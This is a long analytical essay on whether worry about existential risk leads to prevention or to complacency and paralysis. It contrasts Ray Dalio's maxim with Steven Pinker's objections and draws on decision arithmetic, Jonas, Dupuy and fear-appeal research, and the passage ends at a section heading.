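# Does worry about existential risk lead to useful prevention, or to complacency and paralysis?

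## Dalio's principle, Pinker's objection and the terms of the dispute

Ray Dalio, the American investor who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, publishes a list of maxims for life and work. In one of them he writes, "If you're not worried, you need to worry", and adds that people who are worried don't need to be. His reason is that worrying about what can go wrong "will protect you", whereas "not worrying about what will go wrong will leave you exposed."

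People disagree about whether that holds for the very largest dangers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war would qualify if it ended civilisation for good, but not if it killed millions and the survivors could rebuild. Some people who think about such risks agree with Dalio that prevention starts with worry. Others, including the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, argue that alarm about the end of the world itself causes harm. In this dispute, worry means repeated, uneasy thought about a possible harm, whether in one person or widely shared in a society. Alarm means a public warning that a grave harm is near or likely, whether or not the warning proves correct. Either can occur without the other.

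### What Dalio means by worry

Dalio's maxim puzzled some readers of his website early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One asked whether he meant that happy people should be sad and sad people happy. Another wondered whether the worriers and the non-worriers should switch roles, and a third thought he was adding to the chaos. Dalio gave them all nearly the same answer, which was that his principle is to worry about "the unacceptably bad scenario" and then "do the things to take it off the table". His example was a well-stocked home, which he called insurance. He told readers to look at China, northern Italy and what was starting around Seattle, to imagine the same thing happening to them, and to get supplies before the shops ran out.

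For Dalio, then, the purpose of worry is to prompt preparation, and it can stop once the preparation is done. A household that has stocked up on food can stop worrying about empty shelves. This example strongly favours his principle, though, because the household controls the remedy, the remedy costs little, and the family can eat the food even if the shortage never comes.

Dalio's printed reason also shifts from what "can" go wrong to what "will". The unworried person in his sentence faces a danger that is coming. The sentence leaves out the person who worries about something that was never going to happen and acts on the worry. Dalio was once that person, or nearly. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Ray Dalio was so broke early in his career*, recounts how Dalio calculated around 1980 that foreign countries owed the United States more than they could repay, and predicted a major debt crisis. Mexico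 did default in 1982, but the slump he expected did not follow. Monetary policy eased, shares rose, and Dalio lost so much that he had to borrow $4,000 from his father for family bills. He says the experience taught him to write down the criteria for each decision and test them against the past. He says it also taught him to diversify, which means spreading money over holdings that do not rise and fall together. By his account, diversification can cut risk by up to 80% without lowering returns. It is a sensible policy for someone who takes his fears seriously but no longer trusts his forecasts, since it gives some protection against bad events he has not foreseen.

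Dalio then applied the maxim to whole societies. Meyer and Murray (2021), in *Ray Dalio sees at least 3 reasons to worry about the future*, a *Fortune* newsletter, report the dangers he listed. He said governments were creating too much debt and money, and he put the odds of a "civil-war-type" disruption in the United States at 30%. He also saw the rise of China as fitting an old pattern of conflict between great powers, and he named climate change as a further danger. When Murray told him that this was a dire picture, Dalio answered with the maxim and added that if people worry about these things "then we can probably avert the bad outcomes." If "the world worries", he told Linda Lacina of the World Economic Forum at Davos the following May, "then we can prevent those kinds of things." He put it most strongly in October 2025. Pringle (2025), in *Ray Dalio says the U.S. is headed for civil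 war*, quotes him as saying that "if you worry then you will take care of what you're worrying about", and so keep it from happening.

Applying the principle to "the world" rather than "you" demands more of worry. A household or an investor only has to get out of the way of a disaster, while a society has to stop it. For that, worry must lead to lasting action that fits the real danger and does more good than harm. Bridgewater began to warn of large risks in the financial system in 2007, but the crisis still arrived in 2008. Pringle counts this as a success for caution. It may well have been one for Bridgewater, but it isn't evidence that a warning can avert a crash. An investor can profit from a disaster that he foresaw and did nothing to prevent, but nobody could benefit from human extinction in this way.

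Dalio himself doubts that societies will overcome their present problems. When Lacina asked him for a leader in history who had steered through a similar situation, he replied that history "does not produce many examples of reaching out and overcoming these." In a *Fortune* commentary on 500 years of history, Dalio (2026) wrote that "nothing is predestined" and that leaders might yet cooperate, but added: "Human nature being what it is, I'm not optimistic." He also advises against some kinds of worry. In NDTV Profit's *Ray Dalio Reveals How He Handles Economic, Geopolitical Shocks*, he recommends the Serenity Prayer, which asks for calm about what one cannot change and courage to change what one can, and says that worrying about things beyond one's influence only creates stress. This advice is compatible with his principle if people can always do something about what worries them, but it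 is unclear whether one citizen can do anything about nuclear war.

The dangers Dalio usually discusses are debt, civil conflict, war between great powers and the climate, not extinction. Even on artificial intelligence, he fears a financial bubble and wider inequality, according to *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2026). Anyone who applies the maxim to human extinction is taking it further than he does in these interviews.

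### Pinker's three objections

Pinker set out the opposing case in a 2018 essay for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He was responding to a growing literature on ways the world might end and to the research institutes that wealthy technologists had funded to study them. He first concedes that, with stakes this high, thinking more about existential risk seems purely beneficial, since the worst result would be a few unnecessary precautions. This is roughly Dalio's reasoning about the stocked home. Pinker then gives three reasons for rejecting it.

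Pinker's first point is that false alarms about catastrophe "can themselves be catastrophic". He cites the imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which he blames for the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons that served to justify the invasion of 2003. He also says the great powers refuse to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, in part because they want to keep the option of using them against bioterrorism or cyberattacks. If he is right about their motive, fear of a hypothetical danger is helping to sustain a known one. Unlike storing tins of food, building missiles or invading a country can kill people whether or not the original danger was real.

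Pinker also argues that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". Climate change and nuclear war are unmistakable threats that will take immense effort to reduce, and he thinks that listing them with exotic scenarios of tiny or unknown probability can only dilute the sense of urgency. He draws on cognitive psychology to support this. People judge small probabilities badly and imagine scenarios instead, so two dangers that are equally easy to picture may seem equally likely. The more ways they can imagine things going wrong, the more likely they think it is that something will.

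That argument contains two separate claims. The claim about a budget is true only if worrying about one danger leaves people with less worry for another. It would be false if, say, preparing for one kind of disaster made people readier to prepare for others. The claim about judgement does not depend on a budget, because people with effort to spare could still spend it on whatever was easiest to picture.

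Pinker says "the greatest danger of all" is that reasonable people will conclude that humanity is finished. They would then see no reason, he argues, to give up the convenience of fossil fuels or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons. He cites a 2013 survey in which most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. He argues that the long list of scenarios makes matters worse here too, because each new one adds to the general sense of doom.

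This report distinguishes three ways of failing: distortion of priorities, paralysis and complacency. Distortion of priorities means that effort goes to the wrong danger, or to a remedy that does more harm than good. It covers both the false alarms and the misspent budget. For example, a couple afraid of burglars bolt iron bars across their bedroom windows, and then cannot climb out when the kitchen catches fire. Paralysis means doing too little because the danger seems too large or too certain to affect, as when a man finds a lump, decides that it must be cancer and must kill him, and never sees a doctor. Pinker fears that talk of doom will have this effect. Complacency means doing too little because the danger seems small, past or already handled by others, as when a tenant leaves a flat battery in the smoke alarm because the building has never had a fire. Dalio's maxim is meant to cure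 complacency, although worry in one group might also cause it in another, if the visible concern of experts persuades everybody else that someone is already dealing with the danger.

Neither the tenant nor the man with the lump does anything, so they look alike from outside, but they need opposite treatment. A fright might send the tenant out for a battery, but it would make the man even less likely to go to the clinic.

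### Where the two men differ

Pinker opposes complacency. He writes that a judicious look at threats should lead us to rank them, find ways to reduce them and act. He thinks overpopulation and resource exhaustion are receding dangers, but he calls climate change and nuclear war real and far from solved. The measures he lists against them include carbon pricing, zero-carbon energy, taking nuclear forces off alert and verified cuts in arsenals. He also approves of tracking asteroids so that a dangerous one can be deflected, a form of existential risk prevention. By his figure, nuclear arsenals have already shrunk by 85 per cent, and he writes that finishing the work will take "enormous amounts of persuasion, pressure, and will". That pressure seems unlikely to arise in a society where nobody is worried.

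Dalio also lists great-power war and climate change as dangers, and he wants people to stop worrying once they have done what they can. He and Pinker could support the same measures against these two dangers.

Dalio and Pinker still choose what to worry about in different ways. Dalio goes by severity, identifying the outcome he could not accept and ruling it out. Pinker goes by how well-founded the danger is and whether known measures would reduce it. Both methods lead to much the same worries about a house fire or a stock-market crash. They differ on dangers of extreme severity and unknown probability, such as the destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence. In 2018 Pinker classed that fear with the Y2K computer bug, which he regards as a largely unfounded scare.

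This part of the dispute continues. After the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a debate, Pinker (2026) wrote *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, which appeared under a statement that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive." Alexander replied somewhat heatedly in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that models keep getting more intelligent and will at some point surpass humans. Pinker returned to the subject that November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which touches on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

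Others share Pinker's objection. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. A Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), argues that such warnings distract from job losses and environmental damage from data centres. This is Pinker's finite-budget argument, with present harms in place of climate change and nuclear war.

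Whether AI could end humanity is a separate question from whether worrying about it does any good, and people on both sides confuse the two. Someone might think the danger is real but the daily talk about it is useless, or think the danger is imaginary and still welcome the safety rules that came out of the scare.

### Why the evidence comes from smaller dangers

Nobody can settle the question by studying human extinctions, because none has happened and nobody would survive one to study whether people had worried beforehand. It is also impossible to run the same century twice to compare a worried population with a calm one.

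The odds are no easier to estimate. Pinker writes that because we "cannot replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes", a stated probability of .01 or .0001 for a catastrophe is essentially a report of the assessor's own confidence. He does not think curves fitted to past wars help much, because the data on the most extreme events are sparse and tend to stray from the curve. The Los Angeles Times column quotes a similar view from Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation. Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction by AI "prophecies" that rest on "critical untestable assumptions", though he and his RAND colleagues acknowledged that such threats "cannot be ruled out". Without a reliable estimate, no one can show whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. Pinker takes that as a reason to discount the danger, but a follower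 of Dalio could as easily take it as a reason to insure against it.

The absence of a disaster does not by itself show whether Dalio or Pinker is right. Pinker compares people who take credit for averting a disaster to a salesman of elephant repellent, who can always point out that there are no elephants about. But sceptics cannot treat the absence of a disaster as proof that the danger was never real, because people may have prevented it. In 2023 Dalio put the likelihood of a third world war at 50%. If no such war comes, he can credit worry for preventing it, and his critics can say that he raised a false alarm.

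Researchers can study smaller threats, and large ones that people foresaw and reduced, such as the hole in the ozone layer. They can sometimes compare people who heard a warning with people who did not, or places that took precautions with places that took none. But small disasters recur and leave survivors who can learn from them, and one person can often take the necessary precautions alone. A frightened smoker can quit without anyone else's agreement, much as Dalio's household can fill its own cupboard, whereas a citizen who wants two governments to disarm depends on both of them to act.

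## What has to be true for worry to reduce a risk

Dalio's argument that worry leads to safety relies on four unstated assumptions: worry leads to action, the action addresses the real danger, it does more good than harm, and it lasts as long as the danger does. Any one of these can fail even if the others hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, worry would reduce the risk only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

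People who doubt that worry leads to action usually point to ignored warnings. Day and Dennis, in *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, write that an organisation will most likely do nothing when it receives a credible warning of trouble whose timing and consequences are uncertain. They recall that little was done after Bill Gates's 2015 talk on the next pandemic. This is weak evidence against Dalio, because many of Gates's listeners may never have worried. A better objection is that even very worried people may do nothing if they think their own contribution would make no difference.

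Worry can also settle on the wrong danger. Conversable Economist's *The Hemingway Law of Motion* (2015) discusses the saying that trouble arrives "gradually, then suddenly", which people can use as an excuse for acting before there is evidence. According to the post, one can almost always find some reason for concern, and anyone who jumps from there to a firm conclusion has a real chance of being wrong. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy describes a different bias. He reports that an English researcher concluded from numerous examples that a community tends to recognise a risk to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. If so, people will worry most about dangers they already know how to handle, and may overlook a danger because it has no remedy yet.

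Preventive war is the standard example of a remedy that does harm. A government sees a rival growing stronger and attacks while it still can. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that such an attacker may win on the battlefield but end up less secure than before. This can happen even if the government was right about the rival.

Worry tends to fade once precautions work, because people see fewer signs of danger, so the action it prompted may not last. Effort can also continue after the danger has passed. *What is Preventing Homeland Security?*, an essay on American counter-terrorism, argues that no leader can comfortably announce that the war on terror is over, and that the war will last as long as industries, bureaucracies and congressional committees are devoted to it.

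### Ten countries and one danger

Suppose ten countries face the same danger. Each can pay 1 towards reducing it, and every payment creates benefits worth 5, spread equally over all ten. A country therefore gets back only 0.5 from its own payment. The table shows one country's net gain or loss.

| | The other nine pay | The other nine abstain |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | +4.0 | −0.5 |
| It abstains | +4.5 | 0 |

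Whatever the others do, each country is 0.5 better off if it abstains. So all ten abstain and gain nothing, when each could have gained 4. This can happen even if every government is very worried about the danger, and none is complacent or thinks the cause is hopeless.

Dalio's household, by contrast, spends 1 on tins and keeps the whole benefit of 5, so it comes out 4 ahead whether or not its neighbours buy any.

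More worry can help the ten countries if it raises their estimate of what is at stake. A government that came to value the benefits of each payment at 12 instead of 5 would count its own share as 1.2, and would pay even if nobody else did. The stakes of human extinction may be that high, so a large country that could noticeably cut the risk by itself would have a selfish reason to do it. For smaller contributions, the countries need an agreement under which each pays only if the others do. Each country then chooses between +4 if all pay and 0 if none do. Worried voters can press for such an agreement, but a voter who spends an evening writing to her representative faces a similar problem on a smaller scale, because she gives up the evening and everyone shares whatever good the letter does.

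### When an alarm is worth acting on

Even a society that can act together has to decide which alarms deserve it. The usual test compares what a precaution can be expected to save with what it can be expected to cost:

probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost + expected harm of the remedy

Because the budget is finite, as Pinker points out, the cost includes whatever good the same money would have done elsewhere.

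A programme that removes a tenth of a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion prevents an expected loss of $10 billion (1% × $10 trillion × 10%). If it costs $4 billion, it seems worth funding. But if the programme itself has a 0.1% chance of causing an equal loss, it also adds $10 billion of expected harm, and the cost and harm together come to $14 billion, more than the $10 billion benefit. The programme lowers the original risk from 1% to 0.9% but adds 0.1% of its own, so the society spends $4 billion without reducing its total risk.

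A precaution can be worth taking even if it wouldn't be under the forecast that seems most likely to be right. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, adapts an example about fire insurance from the economist Martin Weitzman. For $200 a year, a householder can buy a policy that pays $500,000 if there is a fire. One adviser, whom she thinks 60% likely to be right, puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, making the policy worth $50 a year. A gloomier adviser, whom she thinks 40% likely to be right, puts it at 1 in 1,000, making the policy worth $500 a year. The average, weighted by her confidence in each adviser, is about $230, so she should buy the policy, although the adviser she trusts more would tell her not to.

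This is the best argument for taking alarming forecasts seriously without believing them, but it can justify terrible remedies too. Rendall also imagines a senator before the 2003 invasion of Iraq who thinks it 40% likely that Saddam Hussein has weapons of mass destruction and will use them, and 60% likely that he lacks them or that the United States can deter him. Rendall concludes that the senator should vote against war, because peace is the better policy in the more probable case. But by the reasoning of the insurance example, the right vote depends on the stakes. If the senator thought an attack with those weapons would be more than two and a half times as bad as the war, and that the war would prevent it, a 40% chance would be enough to justify invading.

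This kind of pricing works poorly for extinction. One can estimate the loss from a flooded city from the cost of rebuilding it, but no one would be left to rebuild after extinction. The size of the loss also depends on how much weight one gives to people who would otherwise have lived later, and philosophers disagree about that. Some writers have been tempted to call the loss infinite. In 2009 Weitzman reviewed 22 climate studies and warned of a small chance of ten or even twenty degrees of warming. From this he derived what he called a "dismal theorem", which says that the worst case might dominate the calculation. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the worst case required several improbable things at once, including governments that stayed complacent despite signs of danger. He added that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" over an endless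 supply of infinitely bad outcomes.

Rendall explains that the test stops working if a loss is infinite, because any chance of that loss, however small, has an infinite expected cost. High emissions might ruin the planet, but cutting them might conceivably cause a depression, which could lead to militarist governments and then nuclear war. Both policies would have an infinite expected cost, so the calculation would give no reason to prefer either. Rendall argues that the loss from extinction is enormous but finite, so probabilities still matter, and he thinks Weitzman agrees.

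That fixes the arithmetic but doesn't always settle the decision. If the loss in the example of the $4 billion programme were a thousand times larger, the $4 billion would no longer matter, but the expected saving and the expected harm would both grow to $10 trillion. The decision would then depend on whether the remedy adds slightly more or slightly less than 0.1% to the risk, and nobody can measure probabilities that precisely for something that has never happened.

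### Jonas's rule

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher at the New School for Social Research, advised people facing decisions of this kind to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in English in 1984, he argued that they should do so even when the hopes are as well grounded as the fears, because they cannot predict the effects of their technology well and cannot undo the worst of them. Gambling with humanity's existence risks losing everything for what is usually a limited gain. Jonas called the method a "heuristics of fear" because he thought that people discover what they value by imagining its loss.

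Jonas meant a more deliberate kind of fear than ordinary dread. Foddai's *Euristica della paura e vincolo dell’incertezza* defends him against the charge of basing ethics on irrational emotion and argues that he held a cognitivist theory, in which fear is a kind of understanding. *한스 요나스의 책임 윤리에서 “공포의 발견법”의 실효성 문제와 보완책* (배, 2023), a Korean article that doubts whether the method works in practice, quotes Jonas as saying that he means the fear that encourages people to act, not the fear that stops them. Jonas thereby excludes paralysis by definition, but whether a frightened public would feel the useful kind of fear is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle.

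The rule is also hard to apply when both options come with a prophecy of doom. Jonas counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats, but a country that closes its reactors may burn more coal and add to climate change, which some people also predict will be apocalyptic. Nordhaus similarly warns that if governments attached infinite weight to their survival, it could be rational for them to fight preventive wars over barely visible shifts of power in the distant future.

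Rendall repairs the rule by applying it only to a few dangers, where we understand well how the disaster could happen and have good reason to think that acting is safer than abstaining. He names runaway climate change and thermonuclear war. This brings Jonas surprisingly close to Pinker, who lists the same two. Olivier Godard's reading of the precautionary principle in environmental law is milder still. In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, he argues that the principle requires authorities to consider threats early but does not require proof that a technology is safe before they permit it.

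Rendall also thinks it was reasonable for the physicist Arthur Compton to consider whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even at odds of about three in a million. He is even reluctant to dismiss the question of whether television broadcasts might attract hostile aliens, though Pinker would presumably take that example as a reason to drop the rule. Rendall suggests that if new technology creates so many such risks that the rule forbids a great deal, the problem may be the technology rather than the rule.

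### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton studied predictions that alter their own outcome. His paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* begins with a theorem by the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." When depositors wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton had already described the reverse in 1936, which he called the "suicidal prophecy" and which is now better known as a self-defeating prophecy. People believe a forecast and act on it, and their actions make it false. For instance, when a radio station reports a traffic jam, drivers may take other roads and the jam may clear.

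Dalio expects warnings to prevent what they predict, while Pinker fears that forecasts of doom will fulfil themselves by making people give up. Jonas was on Dalio's side. *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as hoping to become a Cassandra in reverse, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true predictions of disaster nobody believed. He wanted people to believe his warnings and prove him wrong by preventing the disaster.

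Successful prevention leaves no disaster to see, so the effort looks unnecessary afterwards. Because of this preparedness paradox, people whose warnings help prevent a disaster get little thanks. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) compares such a person to the captain of the Titanic, whom people blame for hitting the iceberg but would hardly have praised for missing it. The post also describes a critic who called the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer exaggerated because the predicted disaster did not happen, and responds that an international treaty was one of the reasons it did not.

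If people take precautions and no disaster follows, the outcome may reveal little about whether the precautions were needed. Suppose a town thinks its dam is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound dam will certainly survive the next big flood. An unsound one has an 80% chance of failing, or only 5% if the town repairs it first. If the dam holds without repairs, the chance that it was unsound drops from 50% to 17%, which is real evidence of a false alarm. If it holds after repairs, the chance drops only to 49%. The townspeople have learned almost nothing about whether they needed the repairs, and both those who demanded them and those who called them a waste can feel that the flood proved them right. To find out, they would need other evidence, perhaps what the engineers found inside the wall or what happened to a similar dam that nobody repaired.

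Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists for a disaster that never came. "To have been wrong may have been their merit", he wrote, in a passage Dupuy quotes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. The "may have been" matters because a crank whose forecast fails can offer the same excuse. It's fairer to judge a precaution by what people knew when they took it. *The Hidden Asymmetry in Personal Preparedness*, a forum post, describes families deciding whether to leave Washington during a nuclear crisis. They can't know beforehand that the diplomats will succeed, so if they leave and nothing happens, they haven't necessarily chosen badly.

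Politicians are nevertheless judged by results, and according to a Marginal Revolution post, this rewards them for handling emergencies rather than avoiding them. The post links this to the British COVID-19 inquiry's finding that planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread.

### How success wears away worry

The preparedness paradox concerns how people see the past, but it also affects what they do next. Let r be the chance of a disaster in a given year, and let w be the level of worry, from 0 for none to 1 for the most possible. With no worry the risk is 10%, and full worry cuts it by four fifths:

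r = 0.10(1 − 0.8w)

Now suppose that each year people worry in proportion to the risk they saw the year before:

w = r/0.10

In the first year everyone is fully worried and the risk falls to 2%. People see this, so the next year their worry drops to 0.2, they take fewer precautions, and the risk climbs to 8.4%. This frightens them again, so their worry rises to 0.84 and the risk falls to about 3.3%. It then goes up to 7.4%, down to 4.1%, and so on, by a smaller amount each time, until it settles at about 5.6%, the level at which people worry just enough to keep the risk steady.

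Worry has done some good here, since a yearly risk of 5.6% is better than 10%. But 5.6% is nearly three times the 2% that the society achieved in its first year. Over twenty years, it gives a 68% chance of disaster, against 33% if the risk had stayed at 2%. Early success is not enough when a disaster would leave nobody to try again. Dalio's assurance that worried people don't need to worry therefore fails if they take it as permission to stop worrying.

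These people go wrong by basing their worry on the risk that remains after their precautions. If they based it on the risk without precautions, which is 10% every year, their worry would stay at 1 and the risk would stay at 2%. They could also choose precautions that keep working when worry fades. A sea wall holds back water even when people in the town aren't thinking about floods, although somebody has to maintain it. Tins of food keep for years, so Dalio's household can safely calm down. An inspection programme that needs new funding every year is much more vulnerable to fading worry.

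The numbers are invented, and real people cannot see a yearly risk move from 2% to 8%. Mostly they see whether a disaster happens. After several quiet years they may conclude that the risk is close to zero, which would make their worry fade even faster than in the example.

### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy has built a philosophy of catastrophe around this loop between a forecast and its effects. He thinks people often know enough to act but can't believe what they know, and that the precautionary principle is wrong to treat a lack of certainty as the obstacle. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 a European war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When it came, he was amazed at how little fuss there was. Dupuy sees this as the general pattern. A catastrophe seems impossible until it happens, so nobody prevents it. If somebody does prevent it,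 it still seems impossible and the effort looks wasted.

To show what might break the pattern, Dupuy retells a parable by Günther Anders, a German philosopher of the nuclear age. Noah is tired of predicting a flood that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if mourning a relative, and a crowd gathers to ask who is dead. He tells them that they are, and that the catastrophe happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

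Dupuy calls his version of this "enlightened doomsaying". He thinks people should treat the catastrophe as part of a fixed future and imagine looking back on the present from after it has happened. He hopes this will make the catastrophe real enough to act on. He acknowledges the obvious contradiction that if the future is fixed, nobody can prevent the catastrophe, and if somebody does prevent it, it was never part of the future.

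Dupuy's solution is to look for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that still comes true after people have reacted to it. In the invented society with its 10% danger, if a forecaster announces a 10% risk, people worry fully and the risk turns out to be 2%. If she announces 2%, people relax and it turns out to be 8.4%. Only a forecast of about 5.6% proves correct once people believe it. Dupuy sees that a certain catastrophe can't be the fixed point, because if fear of it always prevented it, there would be no catastrophe left to fear. He therefore adds a small chance of failure, which he labels ε. His maxim is to form an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make people block it, "barring an accident". He argues that the chance of an accident keeps the catastrophe in the future, so people can go on fearing it.

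On an ordinary reading, this is good advice never to let people believe that the danger has gone completely. Dupuy rejects that reading and insists that the accident is part of the actual future, not one possibility among several. It's hard to see what a government would gain from accepting his claim. It can tell people that the risk would return if the precautions stopped, which is true and doesn't require a new theory of time.

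Dupuy's claim about motivation matters more for the dispute between Dalio and Pinker, but he supports it with parables and recollections instead of measurements. His argument requires people to work harder against a disaster they regard as fixed than against one they regard as possible. The survey that Pinker cites is evidence for the opposite. Even the carpenter in the parable doesn't fit the claim well, because he helps only in the hope that the prophecy will prove false. An ark, much like a well-stocked home, also protects the people inside without preventing the disaster.

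*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a 2016 forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler argument. When a forecaster warns that there will be a disaster unless somebody acts, listeners discount the warning because they know that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster may do more to change what people do, which may be why forecasters make so many of them. If so, forecasters who want to be useful have a motive to sound gloomier than they are, which gives the public a reason to trust them less.

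### Disasters that people can see coming

The post's main, optimistic argument is that forecasters tend to extend present trends and forget how hard people will work to change them. The post calls this "sleepwalk bias". One example is Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution.

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, had a "law of slow-moving disasters": "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed." He described it in a telephone interview recounted in *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything"*. He applied the law to the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence, and expected that to turn out all right too.

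Readers of the sleepwalk post disputed Adams's evidence. He had listed four disasters that never arrived: Malthus's famine, nuclear war, the end of oil, and the collapse of the American economy under its debts. One reader pointed out that the deficit had shrunk while the debt kept growing. Another said that Malthus expected famine only if population grew without limit, which it had not. A third doubted that the Cold War belonged on the list. The two sides had come close to a nuclear launch several times, and then the Soviet Union's collapse surprised everyone, which is different from foreseeing a disaster and finding a way to avoid it.

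Other readers offered counterexamples, such as the First World War, the Titanic and the financial crisis of 2008. Adams could reply that these came too quickly. Climate change is harder for him to exclude, since people have watched it coming for decades. One reader called it a disaster that had happened despite the warnings, but another asked whether it had happened at all. The law sets no deadline, so its defenders can always say that people are still working on an unsolved problem. A fair test would need a complete list of slow disasters that people foresaw, including those they failed to stop. Such a list could never include extinction, and one reader noted that it would be hard to assemble.

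Slowness may even make matters worse, because a society with fifty years' notice could get used to the damage instead of repairing it. Dupuy (2022), in *« Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement »*, fears a long downward spiral more than a single great catastrophe because people have an astonishing ability to adjust to misery and oppression.

The sleepwalk post itself claims much less than Adams does. It offers the bias as one reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, which other reasons might outweigh, and it sets out when societies are most likely to fail:

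- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- People can't easily tell whether it is coming.
- They can see it, but more immediate concerns crowd it out.
- Conflict or free-riding prevents them from acting together.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than they thought.

Climate change appears under two of these headings, immediate concerns and free-riding. Advanced AI appears as a possible example of a danger that people may not see clearly in time.

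Another weakness of Adams's law, which the post mentions briefly, is that an optimistic prediction can make itself false as easily as a pessimistic one. When people averted a disaster on his list, they did so partly because somebody had worried about it. In the invented society, people who trusted the law completely would stop worrying and face the full 10% risk.

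## Experiments with frightening health messages

Psychologists have been testing Dalio's first assumption, that worry leads to action, since the early 1950s. Most of their experiments use fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to get people to take a recommended action. An example is a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, next to the number of a quitting helpline.

Researchers randomly assign people to receive a frightening message, a milder one or none, then compare the groups' attitudes (is smoking bad?), intentions (do you plan to quit?) or behaviour (did you quit?). Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a large difference afterwards probably comes from the message. This is harder to establish with a survey, because people who already worry about their lungs may differ from others in many ways.

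### Can a message be too frightening?

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students a fifteen-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. They wrote three versions that differed in how frightening they were but had the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. Boster and Mongeau, in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, cite the result as a case of people following the advice more when the message frightened them less.

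Janis and others concluded that fear helps only up to a point. As Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues describe the theory in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a mild message gives people little reason to act and a moderate one gives them more, but a very frightening one makes them stop listening, avoid the subject or disparage the message. Janis and Terwilliger (1962) looked for this resistance by having 31 adult smokers read either a strongly or a mildly threatening text about smoking. They concluded that strong fear motivates people to build up defences against the text.

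Other researchers got the opposite result. According to *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals*, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues found that a very frightening message persuaded more Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots than a moderate one did. The same article reports several successful replications of the dental experiment, although one team could not make Air Force recruits feel different degrees of fear about their teeth. In other experiments, the amount of fear made no difference.

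### Witte's two judgements

Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to reconcile these results. As *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) summarises it, a person who receives a warning makes two judgements.

A person who sees a frightening health message first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (her susceptibility). If she doesn't feel threatened, she ignores the message. If she does, she then judges efficacy, which combines her belief that the remedy works (response efficacy) with her belief that she can carry it out (self-efficacy). When efficacy seems high enough to match the threat, she deals with the danger by following the advice. When it seems too low, she deals with her fear instead, by denying the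 danger or avoiding the subject.

Suppose a woman reads in a leaflet that many women die of breast cancer, that one in fourteen will get it, and that "You also run that risk!" (The Dutch researchers Siero, Kok and Pruyn tested wording like this in 1984.) She feels threatened. The leaflet recommends that she examine her own breasts regularly, and says this is easy and a good way to find a tumour early. She believes it and puts a reminder in her diary.

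In a 2004 experiment, Roskos-Ewoldsen, Yu and Rhodes told some participants that self-examination was difficult to carry out and less effective at detecting cancer. A woman who reads this in an otherwise identical leaflet is just as frightened as one who reads that self-examination is easier and more effective, but the leaflet gives her nothing useful to do. She may tell herself that nobody in her family has had cancer, or throw the leaflet away and try to think about something else. On Witte's account, a still more frightening leaflet would make her more evasive, but would make the other woman more determined.

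The model separates complacency from paralysis. The tenant who ignores his smoke alarm is complacent, because he stops at the first judgement and sees no threat. The man who is sure that his lump will kill him sees the threat but is paralysed at the second judgement.

The model may also explain some of the conflicting experimental results. A Yale senior could guard against tetanus by walking to a clinic for a free injection, while looking after one's teeth takes daily effort for life, though teenagers can manage it. But this kind of explanation is too easy to give afterwards, because whenever a frightening message fails, a supporter of the model can say that efficacy must have been low. A proper test has to vary efficacy as well as fear, or at least measure efficacy.

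### The average effect

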